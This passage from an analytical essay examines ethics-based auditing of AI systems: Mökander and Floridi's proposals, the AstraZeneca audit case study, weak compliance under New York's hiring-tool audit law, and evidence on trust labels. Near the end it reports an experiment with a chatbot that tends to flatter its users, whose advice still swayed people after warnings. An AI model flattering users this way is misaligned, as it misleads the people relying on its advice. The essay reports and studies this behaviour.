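Some companies would presumably do better than that. A manager who didn't know about a problem may be glad to fix it, and Mökander found that companies also have legal, financial and reputational reasons to want audits. These motives are probably strongest when the repair is cheap and weaker when the harmful feature is profitable, as with a model that favours people who run up late fees.

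The costs may also discourage companies from having audits at all. Mökander and colleagues expect them to burden small companies more, and they fear a race to the bottom in which developers move to countries with the laxest rules. The Gujarat plants' improvement is encouraging, but they operated in a regulated market, where an accurate report could have consequences.

### Authorised agencies

Mökander and Floridi propose that governments keep the power to impose sanctions and authorise independent agencies to conduct the audits. They want to avoid a shift of power from courts to private actors, but they warn that overly strict laws could stifle innovation. In the longer paper, Mökander and colleagues compare such an agency to the US Food and Drug Administration, which tests and approves medicines.

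By the time of his thesis, Mökander had a different design in mind, in which the public body would authorise the auditors and approve their procedures but not evaluate AI systems itself. Companies that published misleading information would pay fines, and complicit auditors would lose their licences.

Either version would answer several of the objections, because a government could require companies to open their records and punish those that ignored the findings. Neither would automatically solve the problem of the fee, since Mökander's licensed auditors would presumably still be paid by the companies they audit. That arrangement failed in Gujarat even with a regulator.

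The proposal also makes the thesis depend on regulation. Mökander and Floridi present ethics-based auditing as a complement to the law, yet much of what would make an audit credible comes from the state. This isn't necessarily a problem, because a complement can depend on what it complements. On Mökander's account, modern financial auditing began with a British law of 1844 that required company directors to give investors audited statements. But the case for voluntary ethics audits is much weaker in a country without laws to back them.

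Mökander offers a parallel that would keep the dependence small. European law lets sellers offer food with or without meat, but forbids them to label one as the other. A similar law for audits could let companies decide whether to be audited and against which principles, and punish only those that misreported the result. This would deal with lying, but companies could still choose weak principles and report the results honestly.

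Some American states are now building roughly this kind of institution, though mainly to check the safety of AI systems. In September 2026 California's governor signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Stan reports that the state is to certify verifiers by 2028, and Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary. Illinois goes further by requiring an audit of AI developers. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law relies on a profession that does not yet exist.

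### A modest thesis

Mökander and Floridi could be claiming either that audits help organisations follow their principles or that audits close the gap between principles and practice. Their abstract suggests the second, stronger claim, since it calls auditing a promising way to "bridge the gap". The rest of the commentary supports the first, because they write that auditing is "not a panacea", should complement regulation and human oversight, and cannot replace ethical reflection by individuals. In the longer paper, Mökander and colleagues say that even where auditing is necessary, it is "by no means sufficient".

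Ten of the 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing concern whether an auditor can verify a company's claims or whether verified claims deserve trust. The argument depends most on these two steps. After two more years of research, Mökander listed 18 constraints. The additions include the difficulty of deciding which systems an audit should cover and employees' lack of interest in taking part. He also wrote that he feared academic researchers had overstated the merits of ethics-based auditing, and concluded that it can help organisations "not solve but continuously manage" some ethical risks.

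The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it isn't automatically true. Mökander warns that a poor audit may do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security, and the Gujarat auditors who reported dirty plants as clean were arguably worse than no auditors. The longer paper's boldest statement is that even imperfect audits "can make a real difference", but that depends heavily on the kind of imperfection. An audit that covers too few systems may still be useful, but an audit may well not be if the company controls the auditor or nobody outside can see the baseline. The argument supports a regulated auditing profession better than it supports the audits that most companies buy today.

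## What audits have achieved in practice

### A year inside AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describe an ethics-based audit at AstraZeneca, a drug company with over 76,000 employees. They followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each.

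The baseline for AstraZeneca's audit was the set of principles its board had published in November 2020, under which its AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". In the last quarter of 2021 an outside firm, unnamed because of a non-disclosure agreement, reviewed the company's overall governance of AI and then examined selected projects more closely. Throughout this process audit, the auditors interviewed managers and read sample documents but never examined code, datasets or model outputs. This surprised some staff, one of whom told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

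AstraZeneca had trouble deciding which systems the principles applied to. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add pointless paperwork to well-established methods. One manager insisted that the team did no AI, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. The company settled for a loose definition and a list of examples. The principles cover an automated test that assigns patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis.

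This was practical but made it hard to compile an inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to pick the projects for close review. Even if managers hid nothing, an auditor who sees only the projects a company offers can verify little beyond claims about those projects.

Standards also differed between business areas, which operate independently and had developed their own governance. Many researchers work with patients or patient data, so they mostly thought of risk as harm to patients, while sales staff thought of it in financial or contractual terms. Mökander and Floridi suggest using one procedure everywhere to check compliance with rules, and letting each area adapt the more open-ended questions about risk. That seems sensible, though it would make results harder to compare across the company.

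Systems bought from outside vendors caused the most serious problem for the audit's conclusions. AstraZeneca's rules call for robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data. For the bought systems, neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully find out. "We don't have access to that data," said one participant, who had already tried to get it. If such systems escape scrutiny, a company could outsource its riskiest projects and still do well in an audit. Mökander and Floridi recommend putting ethical requirements into procurement and contracts, which would help only if vendors agreed to them.

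The clearest benefit came before the auditors had reported anything. The approaching audit gave managers a reason to talk to their teams about the principles, and business areas a reason to set up procedures they could show the auditors. This supports the claim that audits improve conduct, at least if conduct includes how people organise their work, and it fits Power's idea that keeping an audit trail shapes an organisation. But one interviewee worried that the preparations were taking up too much attention, and had to remind colleagues that the audit was not the reason for doing the work. Even during the audit, parts of the company had not heard of the document explaining how to apply the principles.

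The case study also gives some support to collaborative auditing. The auditors asked open-ended questions instead of working through a checklist, and according to Mökander and Floridi the most fruitful moments came when the auditors and the company's experts argued about how to measure properties such as fairness. These discussions may well have improved people's thinking, but the study did not test whether the auditors became more lenient, so the worry about independence remains.

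The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person. About four full-time staff had also been coordinating AstraZeneca's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. AstraZeneca can easily spare that much staff time, but 2,000 hours would be a tenth of a ten-person start-up's annual work. A smaller company would have fewer systems and managers to examine, but technical tests would add to the work.

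Mökander and Floridi argue that companies still have clear incentives to pay for audits, partly because fixing a software bug in testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. That figure is for ordinary bugs, and it supports their argument only if ethics audits find problems early that the company would otherwise have had to fix later.

The researchers acknowledge two larger limits of the study. They observed the difficulties of conducting an audit and did not measure its effect on any AI system. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the university administered the money. The unflattering details suggest that the funding did not make the study promotional, but the company still controlled much of what the researchers could see. The case shows that a large company can go through an ethics-based audit and that preparing for one can change its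 internal routines, but it remains unknown whether AstraZeneca's systems became fairer or safer.

### Other evidence from the auditing market

Voluntary audits elsewhere have left little evidence of their effects either. *AI auditing* (2024) covers three consultancies involved in prominent audits, ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, and concludes that the direct impact of their work is unclear. ORCAA's work had some indirect influence on a White House blueprint for AI ethics. Private audit reports may have led clients to fix problems without leaving any public trace, but such fixes would give outsiders no reason to trust those clients more.

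Practitioners interviewed for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) reported that external audits were in active use only in finance. Four complained that nobody had defined what makes an audit effective, and three said their companies didn't think they needed one. Only two mentioned the cost. One pointed out that audit paperwork is useless when lawyers withhold it under legal privilege. These numbers are small, but they suggest that cheaper audits alone would not create much demand.

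*Audit Cards* (2025) interviewed ten experts familiar with a newer activity, the evaluation of AI models. They thought that the quality of an audit depends greatly on the auditor, yet many reports give few details of how the evaluators were chosen or trained. Some evaluators leave this out because they lack time, and others because they believe the technical details are enough. Readers then have to trust that the auditor is competent, although audits are meant to replace trust with verification.

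### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Mökander and Axente would not call these legal audits ethics-based. But they still test several premises of ethics-based auditing, because the law combines a fixed procedure with an outside auditor and public reporting.

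The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through a screening tool, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, though it may then have to answer to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

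In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for employers' published audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

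The other 253 may not have been breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance by carrying more weight than any other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same model and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law, has no relevant tool, or has put the report somewhere hard to find.

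Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. However, people in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues, in a companion study, that many and perhaps most of the tools on the market would fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers may reasonably prefer a possible city fine to publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. If so, the audits published under the requirement were skewed toward favorable results, and readers would be mistaken to trust employers because of them.

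Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of the audits in a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The results were less uniformly good than in the earlier sample, as 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, although the two studies count different things, since one audit contains many ratios. But most of the figures were hard to rely on, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and several were missing it for more than half.

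Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 20 applicants have no recorded sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If they were all women and it selected them, the ratio rises to about 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds wherever auditors disclosed how many records were incomplete, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about a measure meant to reveal discrimination.

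Other audits had little connection with the employer's hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies on tools from the vendor HireVue seem to have shared some underlying analyses. Auditors may also use test data if there is too little real data, and some made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit may reveal nothing about the tool, even if the auditor is independent and the procedure is documented.

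Vendors and auditors made bold claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Using audits to support such claims is close to what Floridi calls ethics bluewashing.

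Publication at least let outsiders discover these problems. Outsiders could not examine AstraZeneca's audit in the same way, because its report was meant for the company's own decision-makers. New York's experience therefore supports publishing audits, even though publication did not make the audits good. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring.

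### Enforcement by the city

Weak enforcement may explain part of this record. New York State's comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same companies.

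Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The city disputed that violations were widespread and blamed limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including those to use technical experts and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

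Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law, because applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them or whether the law covers it. The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Better enforcement could make more audits public and catch the worst ones, but employers would still decide whether they need an audit, and the rules would still set no standard for the result.

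Local Law 144 is only a partial test of what Mökander and Floridi proposed. It requires an independent auditor and gives a public authority the power to impose fines, but the city does not authorise the auditors and barely used its power to fine in the first two years. The results are evidence that independence and a regular procedure are not enough, but they are weaker evidence about what a well-funded agency could achieve with trained auditors and full access to the tools.

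### Whether audits and labels raise trust

Job applicants in New York could hardly have based their trust on the audits, since even trained students usually failed to find them. A simple seal of approval might reach more people, but the evidence on whether seals raise trust is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites an experiment in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust, while *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. Results for online shops are also mixed. Kim and colleagues found no effect of labels in 2008, perhaps because participants didn't recognise or understand them, but a 2016 study found that assurance seals raised trust and eased customers' concerns.

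One proposed explanation is that labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy. People who already trust it have little room to trust it more, and a label may not persuade people who strongly distrust it. This could reconcile some of the results, but it also means the benefit is smaller than promised. For example, a lender with a terrible reputation may gain little from even an honest audit.

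Labels may raise trust without helping people tell good systems from bad ones. Both papers describe labels as cues that people can process quickly, without studying how they were awarded. If people use seals this way, a careless auditor's seal might raise trust about as much as a careful auditor's. An experiment that only compares trust with and without a label cannot show whether the label helps people or misleads them. To find out, researchers would have to attach labels of varying reliability to good and bad systems and see whether people trust the good ones more.

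Telling users about a system's faults may not change their behaviour much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers showed 2,610 participants a chatbot that tends to flatter its users, with no label or one of three warnings. A notice that the adviser was an AI made no detectable difference. Warnings that it was sycophantic lowered people's trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. The drop in trust in its performance was below 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings had only a limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people.

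The experiment used warnings rather than audit results, and a critical report from a respected auditor might influence people more. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that people who learn of a flaw will protect themselves from it, since they may think slightly less of the system and follow its advice anyway. Audits are probably more useful to regulators, corporate buyers and others who can act on them professionally than to the public, whose trust Mökander and Floridi hope to strengthen.

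### Auditing institutions in late 2026

Lawmakers have increased demand for audits since the commentary appeared. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. The paper adds that auditors still often cannot get the data they need, and that not every audit has to be published.

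Only some of the conformity assessments under the EU's AI Act involve an independent third party. In the AstraZeneca study, Mökander and Floridi also point out that most AI systems fall outside the Act's high-risk class. Unless another law applies, companies choose whether to have those systems audited.

Recognised qualifications for auditors are only beginning to appear. California's scheme comes closest to the authorised profession Mökander describes in his thesis, but companies that want an audit against their own ethical principles still have to judge for themselves whether an auditor is any good.

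Outside audits of the leading AI developers also depend largely on the developers' consent. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* stressed that outsiders can access proprietary models only if the developer agrees. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if the signatories keep their promise, the tests will mainly assess whether models are dangerous. A model could pass and still treat loan applicants unfairly or violate a principle its developer has published.
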